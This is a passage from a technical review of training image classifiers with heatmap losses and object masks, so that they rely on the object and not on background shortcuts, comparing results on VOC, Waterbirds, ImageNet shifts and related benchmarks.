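$M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A^{+}$ is the map with its negative values set to zero. Researchers had previously used this energy score only to evaluate heatmap methods. It is differentiable, so Rao and colleagues also used $-E$ as a loss, called the energy loss.

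They compared it with three older losses. Two use only the map's positive values, divided by the largest one. The L1 loss is the average absolute difference between these values and the box mask, while a cross-entropy loss rewards high values inside the box and ignores those outside. The third loss extends the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* to any kind of map. It divides the map by its largest absolute value and sums the squared values outside the box, so negative values count too.

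Suppose a picture is a two-by-two grid of cells and the box covers the top row. The object fills only the top left cell, and the bottom right cell contains a shortcut.

| What the map highlights | Energy score | L1 loss | Cross-entropy loss | Outside-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 |
| Whole box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole box, plus shortcut at half strength | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
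| Whole picture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The first two maps both get a perfect energy score, so the classification loss can determine which parts of the box the network uses. The L1 loss is lower for the map that leaks onto the shortcut than for the map that highlights only the object. Training with the L1 loss therefore pushes the network towards the background inside the box, even if some attribution falls on the shortcut. *Learning from the Right Regions* does not constrain where attribution falls inside the box for the same reason.

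The energy score measures only the heatmap, so a model can score high without relying on the annotated evidence. The four-cell network with two cancelling channels has an energy score of 1 even though its class score comes entirely from the shortcut, because negative values in the map don't count toward the energy score.

### Three kinds of network at two depths

The main networks were versions of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, two collections of photographs that can each show several kinds of object. Every version had its own heatmap method:

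- For the standard network, the map multiplies each input value by its gradient.
- X-DNN is a variant that gives exact integrated gradients in one backward pass. Other networks need several, which makes the method expensive to use in training.
- In a B-cos network, the output for a given picture $x$ equals $W(x)\,x$, where the weights $W(x)$ depend on the picture. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives contributions that add up to the class score.

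Rao and colleagues treat B-cos maps as faithful by design. The contributions account for the score exactly, but blanking one pixel changes the weights on all the others, so the map doesn't directly predict the effect of removing a region. *Attri-Net* (2024) applies the energy loss to another model whose explanation is part of how it makes decisions.

The researchers computed each map at the input, the last convolutional layer and layers in between. At the last layer, input times gradient is the same as Grad-CAM except that Grad-CAM drops negative values, and the two gave similar results. The last-layer findings for input times gradient therefore apply to Grad-CAM losses too.

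A heavier loss weight usually improves the heatmap and worsens recognition, so no single network is best. For each combination of loss, layer and network, Rao and colleagues tried three weights and kept every checkpoint that no other checkpoint beat on F1, energy score and IoU together.

The energy loss gave the best energy scores for a given F1, and the L1 loss almost always gave the best IoU. This is unsurprising, because each loss resembles the measure on which it did best. A more informative comparison used exact object masks, which exist for part of the VOC test set and played no role in training. Within the boxes, the energy loss put more of the map on the object itself than the L1 loss did.

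At the input layer, the B-cos network reached an energy score of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The other two networks had lower best scores and larger drops in F1. X-DNN reached 62.3% with an F1 of 68.9%, and the standard network reached 55.8% with an F1 of 69.0%. Rao and colleagues suspect that the pixel-level maps of these two networks are too noisy to optimise well. At the final layer, all three networks improved.

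Applying the loss at an intermediate layer of the B-cos network improved its pixel-level map about as much as applying it at the input, and training ran 1.7 times as fast. The improvement therefore carried over to a layer where the loss was not applied, though the heatmap method was the same at both layers.

Recognition usually got slightly worse as the heatmaps improved, though there were exceptions, such as an X-DNN whose energy score rose by 7.2 points and F1 by 1.4. The test photographs contain the same shortcuts as the training ones, so a network that no longer uses riders as a cue for bicycles may score lower.

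### Few boxes and loose boxes

With boxes on 1% of the VOC training pictures (25 pictures), the energy score rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with F1 falling by 2.5. Boxes on 10% of the pictures worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Rao and colleagues raised the weight of the energy loss a hundredfold to make up for the missing annotations.

They also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. The energy loss gave almost the same results as with the original boxes, while the L1 loss gave much worse ones. The four-cell example shows why. If the box grows to three cells, a map on the object alone still has an energy score of 1, but its L1 loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

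The experiment tested this robustness only with boxes that are too large. A box that cuts off part of the object, or sits beside it, would make the energy loss penalise the right evidence. Loose boxes also include more of the surroundings. If a box covers the whole picture, every map scores 1 and the loss provides no training signal.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds-100 is an artificial dataset in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training pictures. They removed pictures with mismatched backgrounds from the validation set, so they could not choose checkpoints that happened to resist the shortcut of relying on the background. Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments showed how much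 that precaution can matter.

The table gives accuracy on birds for two of the networks. Guided results are averages over four runs (two random seeds, each with two choices of annotated pictures), and unguided results are averages over two.

| Network and loss | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 99.4% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 96.5% | 68.7% |
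| B-cos, energy at input | 99.2% | 40.4% | 56.1% | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, L1 at input | 99.3% | 37.0% | 51.1% | 97.2% | 69.5% |
| Standard, none | 99.4% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 97.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard, energy at final layer | 99.5% | 56.1% | 60.7% | 97.0% | 78.1% |
| Standard, L1 at final layer | 99.5% | 57.1% | 55.4% | 96.7% | 77.8% |

Unlike the map scores, these figures help show what the networks use to classify the birds. A network that changed only its map and kept using the background would still call a landbird on water a waterbird. The guided networks therefore came to rely more on the bird, but only partly. Even the standard network with the energy loss got 44% of the landbirds on water wrong, not far from guessing. Better maps also did not go with larger gains. The B-cos network had the best pixel-level maps on VOC but gained only 2.5 points overall here with the energy loss at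 the input, while the standard network gained 7.3 at the final layer.

Rao and colleagues then reversed the task, training the networks to classify the background as land or water, with everything outside the box annotated as evidence. Bird and background always match in training, so the two tasks have the same training labels. They also use the same loss, and only the annotated region differs. The comparison therefore works as a control, although they do not present it as one.

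The next table shows how often networks trained with the energy loss classified a mismatched picture by its bird instead of its background. Each cell gives the rate for landbirds on water, then for waterbirds on land. The last column is 100% minus the reported accuracy on the background task.

| Network and layer | No guidance | Bird marked | Background marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 37.2 / 43.4 | 40.4 / 56.1 | 29.8 / 37.2 |
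| B-cos, final | 37.2 / 43.4 | 41.0 / 53.1 | 29.9 / 39.8 |
| X-DNN, input | 39.8 / 38.6 | 47.0 / 49.2 | 32.4 / 36.1 |
| X-DNN, final | 39.8 / 38.6 | 42.5 / 54.2 | 34.7 / 37.7 |
| Standard, input | 39.6 / 53.7 | 42.4 / 47.9 | 49.3 / 47.6 |
| Standard, final | 39.6 / 53.7 | 56.1 / 60.7 | 40.6 / 43.5 |

In five of the six rows, networks followed the bird 8 to 19 points more often when the annotation marked the bird than when it marked the background. A general smoothing effect would not depend on which region was marked, so the content of the boxes must have mattered. Some rates varied by up to 10 points between runs, but the direction is consistent.

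The exception is the standard network guided at the input, where marking the bird had no advantage. In this setting, the L1 loss raised overall accuracy on birds from 70.8% to 73.1%. That gain could be misleading, because the same loss made the network follow the bird on more landbirds on water when the background was marked (52.0%) than when the bird was marked (46.1%).

### Shuffled boxes and damaged regions

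*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* includes a more conventional control, with boxes taken from other pictures. Its networks identify bird species. Its main method trains a small gate to match the box and multiplies the features by the gate before classification. The loss does not include the Grad-CAM map. The localisation score measures how well boxes drawn from that map match the true ones.

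| Training of ResNet-50 | Localisation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 74.9% |
| Loss directly on the map | 0.769 | 73.7% |
| Gate | 0.715 | 74.8% |
| Gate, boxes from other pictures | 0.619 | 73.4% |

About a quarter of the gate's improvement remained with the wrong boxes, so most of it depended on the right ones. To test whether the gated network also relied more on the bird, the researchers added noise and blur to the same regions for both networks. With only the background damaged, the gated network was right 72.0% of the time and the ordinary network 71.1%. With only the bird damaged, the figures were 2.1% and 4.8%. The ordinary network had evidently relied on the bird already, and the gate improved the map a lot while changing the network's reliance on the bird only slightly. A further test with a shortcut planted in the background showed that a map concentrated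 on the object does not guarantee robustness to the shortcut.

With Swin-T, a transformer, the gate raised the localisation score from 0.280 to 0.896. The researchers then recomputed the maps while holding the gate's values constant during differentiation, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The score fell to 0.256, below that of ordinary training. The gain had come from Grad-CAM displaying the gate, which was trained on the boxes, and not from better features. The same check on ResNet-50 lowered the score only from 0.715 to 0.712. The Swin-T result shows that misleading maps like those Heo and colleagues trained on purpose can also arise by accident.

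### Correcting a gender classifier

The L1 loss in Rao's comparison comes partly from work on interactive correction, in which a person looks at a network's heatmaps and redraws the bad ones. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, tried this on a network that classifies people in COCO photographs as male or female, a binary scheme they acknowledge is too simple. Such networks can use objects like kitchenware or snowboards as cues.

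An annotator checked the maps of 750 validation pictures and judged 232 unreasonable because they missed the person's relevant features or included irrelevant objects. The annotator then drew new maps for the 295 pictures with an unreasonable map or a wrong prediction. Fine-tuning on these maps raised IoU on 750 test pictures from 0.23 to 0.36, and the share of maps that raters found reasonable from 45.2% to 81.6%. The rise in accuracy, from 82.13% to 82.93%, was not significant. In a second study, Gao and colleagues found significant accuracy gains when training pictures were scarce.

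*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, February 2026) uses COCO's person masks instead of an annotator to correct an EfficientNet-B0 five pictures at a time. It compares the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* with CAIPI, which adds copies of a picture with the surroundings recoloured and the label unchanged, and with a combination of the two. The table gives the Grad-CAM setting with the best overlap for each method, plus the CAIPI setting with the best accuracy. Overlap is the Dice score, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

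| Method | Overlap with person | Share of map on background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.316 | 74% | 74.58% |
| CAIPI, best overlap | 0.502 | 58% | 66.10% |
| *Right for the Right Reasons* loss | 0.328 | 67% | 71.12% |
| Combination | 0.487 | 51% | 73.32% |
| CAIPI, best accuracy | 0.343 | 70% | 75.42% |

CAIPI does not optimise the heatmap, so its better overlap with the human annotations is more informative than the same improvement from a heatmap loss would be. But the version with the best heatmap lost 8.5 points of accuracy. Only one CAIPI setting was more accurate than the baseline. Its gain amounts to about two pictures on the stated test set of 257, but the reported percentages fit a test set of 118, which would make the gain one picture.

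Satriani and colleagues also report that errors became more evenly split between women and men. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people at first and 52.0% with the best-overlap version of CAIPI. But total errors rose from 25.4% to 33.9% of the pictures, so the network misclassified both groups more often, and the balance improved because errors on men increased more. The person masks also include clothing, so nothing discouraged the network from relying on stereotypical clothes.

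Both studies judged success mainly by heatmaps. Neither reports accuracy separately for pictures that contradict a stereotype, such as a man with kitchenware, so they don't show whether the corrected networks stopped using such objects.

### Learning from a marked region without a heatmap loss

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) judged their method by the model's behaviour because they consider many heatmaps poor guides to what a model does. They also argue that the gradients of a heatmap loss and a label loss can conflict and stall training.

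Their method alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second feeds the network a copy of the picture in which only the marked region is visible, and trains an added linear layer to make the features of the whole picture resemble those of the masked copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(f(x'))\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(m(f(x)))\big).$$

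Here $f$ is the convolutional part of the network, $x'$ is the masked picture, and $m$ is the added layer. This step changes only $m$. The classifier then takes the output of $m$ as its input.

To check whether networks had learned the intended rule, Tao and Shokri tested them on new shapes that follow the same rule. They trained on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then removed the bodies. They also trained on triangles pointing up or down, then tested on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. These are average accuracies over 30 small networks:

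| Training set | Labels only | Input-gradient penalty | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 100 triangles | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The gains are large, but Tao and Shokri ran no control with randomly placed regions.

They also argue that explanations save money. At the prices they quote, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box 3.6 cents, so a picture with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Fifty annotated pictures of foxes and cats gave 75.0% accuracy for $2.40, while labels alone needed 500 pictures and $6.00 to reach 75.4%. The advantage disappears at higher accuracies, where 500 annotated pictures gave 87.4% for $24.00 and 1,500 labelled ones gave 88.1% for $18.00. Boxes still make sense where extra pictures are hard to find, as with rare diseases.

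In the last test, a small square in the training pictures revealed the label, and the test pictures had no square. With 1,000 pictures of foxes and cats, accuracy was 60.1% with labels alone, 60.5% with the gradient penalty and 72.8% with feature matching. Feature matching had reached 90.3% without the squares in training, so the shortcut still lowered its accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 23.6 for labels alone. On photographs of two similar bird species, feature matching scored 87.8% and labels alone 69.8%. But networks trained on labels alone had scored only 68.4% without the squares, so they apparently never learned the shortcut, and feature matching's higher score reflects better recognition of birds rather than resistance to the squares.

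## Vision transformers: object masks drawn by people and by models

Most of the networks covered so far were convolutional, and people marked the evidence for nearly all of them. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) used 1,500 object masks to fine-tune vision transformers, a newer kind of network. They found that another model's masks worked about as well as human ones. Researchers have since obtained the target region from text prompts, from the editing process behind a synthetic picture, and from the network they are training.

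### From attention weights to a relevance map

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It adds a classification token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token collects information from all the others in proportion to a set of attention weights. Several such sets, called heads, work in parallel. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the classification token alone.

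The attention weights of a single layer make a poor heatmap. They don't show whether the collected information helped the class, and after the first layer each token already contains a mixture of patches. The method that Chefer and colleagues used addresses both problems. Write $A$ for a layer's attention weights and $s$ for the class score. Then each layer updates a table $R$ of how relevant every token is to every other:

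$$\bar A=\underset{\text{heads}}{\text{mean}}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A}\odot A\Big)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R .$$

The plus sign sets negative values to zero. $R$ starts with each token relevant only to itself. After the last layer, the classification token's row of $R$ is the heatmap, with one value per patch.

For example, a picture might have one object patch and one background patch. In the first layer, the background token collects information from the object token ($\bar A=0.5$). In the second layer, the classification token collects information from the background token ($\bar A=0.4$). All other entries of $\bar A$ are zero. After the first layer, the background token's row holds 0.5 for the object and 1 for itself. The second layer adds 0.4 times that row to the classification token's row, so the heatmap is 0.2 on the object and 0.4 on the background.

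The map assigns the object some relevance even though the classification token never used it directly. But the ratio of one to two comes from the update rule, which always counts a token's own patch in full. The classification token may have used only the object information stored in the background token. In that case, a penalty on background relevance would penalise object evidence.

### Fine-tuning on 1,500 pictures

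Write $r$ for the heatmap, $S$ for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $p$ for the predicted probabilities and $\hat c$ for the class the network currently ranks first. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}=\text{MSE}\big(r\odot(1-S),0\big),\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}=\text{MSE}\big(r\odot S,1\big),\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}=\text{CE}(p,\hat c),$$

$$\mathcal{L}=0.8\,\big(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}\big)+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} .$$

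MSE is the mean squared error and CE is cross-entropy. The first term lowers relevance on the background, and the second raises it on the object. The second has a small weight because it pushes relevance to be equal everywhere on the object, and Chefer and colleagues wanted the network to still be able to concentrate on particular features. The third term is meant to keep the predictions from drifting while the map changes. It makes the network more confident in its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

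The training set had three pictures from each of 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with human-drawn masks from an existing collection. Every network trained for 50 epochs with the same loss weights, and only the learning rate varied. As a rule of thumb, the researchers chose the highest rate that lowered validation accuracy by no more than 2% to 3%, so the choice did not depend on the shifted tests.

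They tested three families of transformer in small (S), base (B) and large (L) sizes. AugReg and DeiT use the same basic design as ViT with different training recipes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that tend to mislead classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. ObjectNet has photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. SI-Score is a synthetic dataset that varies an object's position, rotation or size, and the table's last column shows the position test. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The second figure averages three runs with different sets of 500 classes, and the standard deviations are all below one point.

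| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | SI-Score, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.5 → 80.3 | 16.0 → 23.6 | 33.8 → 36.1 | 35.1 → 41.7 | 33.3 → 38.6 |
| ViT-L | 82.9 → 82.0 | 19.0 → 25.0 | 36.6 → 38.6 | 37.4 → 42.6 | 31.6 → 36.6 |
| AugReg-S | 81.4 → 79.8 | 13.0 → 18.3 | 31.2 → 34.1 | 34.3 → 39.1 | 32.4 → 36.4 |
| AugReg-B | 84.4 → 83.0 | 23.9 → 30.9 | 41.0 → 45.3 | 41.4 → 47.0 | 40.5 → 43.8 |
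| AugReg-L | 85.6 → 84.8 | 34.7 → 42.2 | 48.8 → 53.9 | 46.5 → 51.7 | 43.8 → 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | 78.1 → 78.7 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 28.2 → 29.3 | 28.3 → 31.5 | 30.7 → 32.2 |
| DeiT-B | 80.8 → 80.6 | 12.9 → 17.2 | 30.9 → 32.7 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 34.5 → 37.0 |

Accuracy rose on every shifted test in the table, while most networks lost a little on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On a set of sketches, the gain was at most 2.2 points, and DeiT-B gained nothing. Chefer and colleagues point out that sketches and art often have no background or a uniform one. This would explain the smaller gains on those images if the training mainly reduced reliance on backgrounds.

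The maps also became more plausible. Their IoU with human object masks rose from 58.3% to 65.8% for ViT-B and from 43.6% to 61.0% for AugReg-L.

### What could come from fine-tuning alone

Classes without masks gained about as much as classes with them. For ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.1 points for both halves of the classes. On ObjectNet it rose by 7.5 points for classes with masks and 6.4 for the others. On the SI-Score tests, the classes without masks gained slightly more on average across the three base-size networks. The network may have learned a general habit of discounting backgrounds, as the researchers hoped. But an effect of further training unrelated to the masks would also raise accuracy in both halves.

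Removing one term at a time helps to separate these explanations. Each cell gives accuracy for ViT-B, then DeiT-B, from a single run.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 / 80.8 | 16.0 / 12.9 | 35.1 / 31.4 |
| All three terms | 80.3 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 17.2 | 42.2 / 35.9 |
| No background term | 81.5 / 81.0 | 19.1 / 13.2 | 39.7 / 33.0 |
| No foreground term | 80.2 / 80.3 | 24.1 / 17.9 | 41.8 / 35.8 |
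| No confidence term | 77.8 / 81.0 | 17.9 / 15.5 | 37.6 / 36.1 |
| True label instead of predicted class | 81.7 / 80.7 | 21.5 / 17.2 | 40.3 / 35.6 |

The background term accounts for most of the gain on ImageNet-A. Without it, ViT-B gained 3.1 points instead of 8.1, and DeiT-B gained 0.3 instead of 4.3. On ObjectNet, ViT-B still gained 4.6 points without it, instead of 7.1. The foreground term made little difference on either test. The confidence term was essential for ViT-B but not for DeiT-B, which did slightly better on ObjectNet without it.

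The heatmap loss therefore contributed to the gains, but it is uncertain how much of that contribution depends on the content of the masks. The study has no run with the confidence term alone and no control with scrambled annotations. Penalizing the relevance of random patches might also have helped, as random regions did with HINT.

For comparison, Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with GradMask and the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons*, using human masks. The two methods raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A to only 17.5% and 18.9%. But both needed separate settings for each network, and the researchers had trouble getting the background losses to converge, so the comparison is a weak test of whether relevance maps are better targets than input gradients.

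The networks' errors give some evidence that fine-tuning changed which parts of an image they use. The original networks called a lemon on grass a golf ball and a bus in snow a snowplough, and fine-tuning corrected both. Pool tables had one of the largest drops in accuracy among the ImageNet-A classes. In the three examples given, the fine-tuned network named an object in front of the table, and it identified that object correctly in two of them. A network that had learned to favour the foreground would make this mistake. However, these are only a few pictures, and the researchers selected the corrected ones as illustrations.

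None of these tests keeps the object fixed and changes only the background. SI-Score comes closest, but it changes the object's position, rotation or size. ImageNet-9, another dataset, does isolate the background, by measuring how much accuracy drops when an object's new background comes from a picture of a random class instead of another picture of the same class. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that vision transformers with an additional de-biasing stage after pretraining improved only marginally on this dataset. So a large gain on a general shifted test does not guarantee that a model relies much less on the background.

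### Masks without annotators

Chefer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with masks from TokenCut, which finds objects by grouping similar patches in a transformer trained without labels. The average changes over the seven networks were almost the same:

| Masks | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | -0.8 | +5.8 | +2.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
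| TokenCut | -0.5 | +6.1 | +2.8 | +1.1 | +5.0 |

The obvious interpretation is that TokenCut finds objects well enough, but it may also be that the exact region matters little. Only a training run with wrong masks could rule out the second explanation.

A successor, *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), offers some evidence that the choice of region matters. It aligns relevance maps with the parts that define an object, such as a bird's beak and wings, while suppressing the background. The paper reports better robustness with masks of these parts than with ordinary object masks. The part masks also cover less of the picture, so the benefit might come partly from a stricter penalty.

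### Target maps from a text prompt

*Learning to Look* (September 2025) trains LeNet, a small convolutional network, to match target maps from the vision-language model WeCLIP+. LeNet's heatmap is a class activation map, a weighted sum of channels, which is what Grad-CAM reduces to in simple networks. The map loss is the KL divergence between this heatmap and the WeCLIP+ map. LeNet trains only on this loss for the first 11 to 13 of 30 epochs, then on classification as well.

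For shifted tests, the researchers used Decoy MNIST, with its grey squares, and ColoredMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in testing.

| Training | ColoredMNIST | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| *Right for the Right Reasons* loss | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Concept distillation | 50.9% | 98.9% |
| Maps from WeCLIP+ | 64.9% | 96.2% |

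The ordinary network almost always followed the colour, so a rise to 64.9% means that the trained network mostly stopped using it. This change is harder to explain by where the evidence is, because the colour is on the digit itself. A penalty outside the digit cannot remove such a shortcut, and the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* had no effect.

For this dataset, the researchers reduced the WeCLIP+ mask to a thin band along the digit's edge. The band still contains the colour, so a network could match the map and still rely on colour. Training on the map first may have helped by building features that follow shapes before the classification loss could reward the use of colour, but the researchers did not test that phase separately.

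The method also requires more human knowledge than "without manual annotation" suggests. For Decoy MNIST, the background prompts included "corner", "patch" and "box", so somebody already knew the shortcut and described it to the teacher model. If nobody knows the shortcut, the teacher's own associations determine the map. A vision-language model that links boats with water might highlight both, and the loss would then train the network to use the water. The researchers acknowledge that the teacher may have its own biases and suggest using several teachers.

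### When the picture is synthetic

In an edited picture, the editing process can reveal which pixels belong to the object. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this in two ways. The first is CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from picture $a$ into picture $b$. With $M$ equal to 1 on pixels from $a$, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ the scores of the two pictures' classes, the extra loss is

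$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\lVert(1-M)\odot\frac{\partial s_a}{\partial x}+M\odot\frac{\partial s_b}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

It penalises each class's score for being sensitive to pixels from the other picture. The mask records exactly which picture each pixel came from, but not whether the pixel shows the object. If the rectangle contains a duck and some water, the network may still use the water to recognise the duck.

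The second way deals with backgrounds directly. An image generator changes the surroundings of the object according to a text prompt. Pixels that change by more than a threshold count as background, and the loss penalises the correct class's input gradient there. Nagano and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on such pictures:

| Training | Bird species (CUB) | Wild animals (iWildCam) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
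| Ordinary | 70.8% | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| Edited pictures | 71.7% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| Edited pictures and gradient penalty | 72.0% | 84.4% | 80.7% |

The penalty added 9.3 points on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, and only 0.3 on ordinary bird pictures. This suggests the network came to rely less on the background. Training on edited pictures had already produced a similar gain without any heatmap loss.

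This study includes a scrambled-annotation control, though for a different task. Nagano and colleagues used VGG16 with CutMix and measured how well boxes drawn from the network's class activation map located birds. The score was 62.3% with CutMix alone and 65.1% with the correct masks. It fell to 60.5% when every pixel of the mask was random and to 61.1% when the penalty covered the whole picture. The content of the masks therefore affected the maps. The same control on Waterbirds would have tested whether it also affected which parts of the image the network uses to classify.

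Small errors in the masks lowered accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.2% when the object region was grown by 30%, and to 81.4% when it was shrunk by 30%. These errors move the edge of a correctly placed mask. A generator that repaints the bird and leaves the water unchanged would cause a worse error, because the penalty would apply to the bird.

### Masks learned inside the network

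*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) uses neither annotations nor a teacher. It adds small branches to a convolutional network that turn the features at several depths into yes-or-no masks of which cells to keep. The network multiplies the features by these masks, merges the results from the different depths and classifies what is left. The classification loss trains the branches. For the shifted tests, a further loss term gradually reduces the share of cells kept to 25% or 35%.

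These masks determine which feature cells reach the classifier, whereas a heatmap loss only penalises an explanation. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Each entry shows accuracy, then the energy score, which is the share of the Grad-CAM map on the bird. For Waterbirds, accuracy is for the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst, and the number after "Waterbirds" is the percentage of training pictures in which the background matches the bird. TravelingBirds also links species to backgrounds in training but not in testing.

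| Masks | Waterbirds-100 | Waterbirds-95 | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 / 57.2 | 81.6 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| Down to stage 1, 25% kept | 73.6 / 60.1 | 91.2 / 77.1 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Down to stage 1, 35% kept | 77.1 / 57.2 | 90.7 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 |
| Down to stage 2, 25% kept | 74.0 / 58.0 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |
| Down to stage 2, 35% kept | 78.1 / 68.5 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 71.0 / 77.7 |

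The large gains in accuracy came on pictures with misleading backgrounds, so these networks did rely more on the birds. The heatmaps alone would not have shown this reliably. In the second masked setting, accuracy on Waterbirds-100 rose by 37.5 points with no change in the energy score. On Waterbirds-95, accuracy rose by 9.1 points while the energy score fell by 5.3.

It is less clear why the masks keep the bird. On Waterbirds-100, the background predicts every training label, so a mask that keeps the background would reduce the classification loss just as much. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to select a few regions will select the most dependable features, but it can't learn from the training labels which features will stay predictive on other data. The masks could also keep the bird because they favour the centre of the picture. The researchers checked this with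 birds at the edge of the picture, where accuracy was still higher with the masks (79.3% against 77.0%).

Hiding a feature cell also doesn't hide all the information from the patch beneath it, because neighbouring cells may already contain some. This matters more in transformers, to which Alshami and colleagues plan to extend the method. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* compares late masks, which hide tokens after the network has mixed them, with early masks, which hide them before. On birds with altered backgrounds, late masking reached only about 76% accuracy even with perfect masks, while early masking reached 86.2% with masks the model discovered itself. The object's tokens had evidently picked up background information that the late masks could not remove.

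### When the supplied mask is wrong

In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues tested several sources of masks with the same method, a loss on the Grad-CAM map of a ResNet-18. One source was SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, and another was the brightness of each pixel, which is unrelated to the object's location. The third was their own masker, a small network trained alongside the classifier to find a region that makes the classifier confident when visible and unconfident when hidden. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures from eight image sources, four of them camera-trap locations.

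| Test pictures | No masks | SAM | Brightness | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61% | 85.51% | 86.90% | 86.91% |
| LabelMe | 80.31% | 77.66% | 78.79% | 80.23% |
| Caltech101 | 99.95% | 99.80% | 99.86% | 99.98% |
| SUN09 | 81.76% | 79.70% | 80.13% | 82.54% |
| Location 38 | 77.37% | 80.02% | 78.04% | 83.62% |
| Location 43 | 74.89% | 72.02% | 70.09% | 72.47% |
| Location 46 | 73.95% | 73.06% | 75.92% | 77.27% |
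| Location 100 | 88.39% | 89.13% | 89.45% | 90.54% |

SAM's masks lowered accuracy in six of the eight cases, and brightness did better than SAM in six. On VOC2007, brightness nearly tied with the learned masks. The accuracies don't support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that masks from outside the method are better than none. The column without masks is also identical to their results for DRE, an earlier method, so it may not come from a separate run. They did not compare the mask sources on shifted pictures.

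SAM generates masks without information about the task, and Hong and colleagues found three kinds of failure: masks of irrelevant things, fragments and nearly empty masks. In one example, the mask mainly covers the surroundings of some dogs. Given a nearly empty mask, the loss from Chefer and colleagues would penalise relevance almost everywhere, including on the object. A mask of the surroundings would train the network towards the shortcut, as happened in most of Rao's networks when the annotation marked the background instead of the bird.

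Learned masks can fail less visibly. Hong's masker searches for whatever makes the current classifier confident. If the classifier recognises boats by water, the best mask covers the water, and the heatmap loss reinforces the shortcut.

*FVG-PT* (2026), a method for adapting vision-language models, produces masks with a segmentation model and estimates how far to trust each one. It trains a small gate to predict whether removing the picture's background gives a lower classification loss than keeping the whole picture. The gate should detect a mask that cuts off the object, but it would not detect one that keeps a shortcut, because the shortcut also lowers the loss on the training pictures.

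## Fake faces and irises: training on regions that people marked

In most of the earlier cases, someone could say in advance where the evidence was, because a boat or a bird has an outline. A synthetic face has no such region because all of it is artificial, and nobody knows which details will reveal a fake from the next generator. The same is true of many attempts to fool an iris scanner, such as with a patterned contact lens or a printed photograph of an eye. The annotations therefore record which regions people considered informative when they tried to spot the fake, and they may have been wrong.

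### Markings from people who were often guessing

In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. The workers were asked to pick either the real face or the fake one and highlight the regions that supported their choice. Their accuracy was about 69%, whereas people in an earlier experiment without highlighting had done no better than chance.

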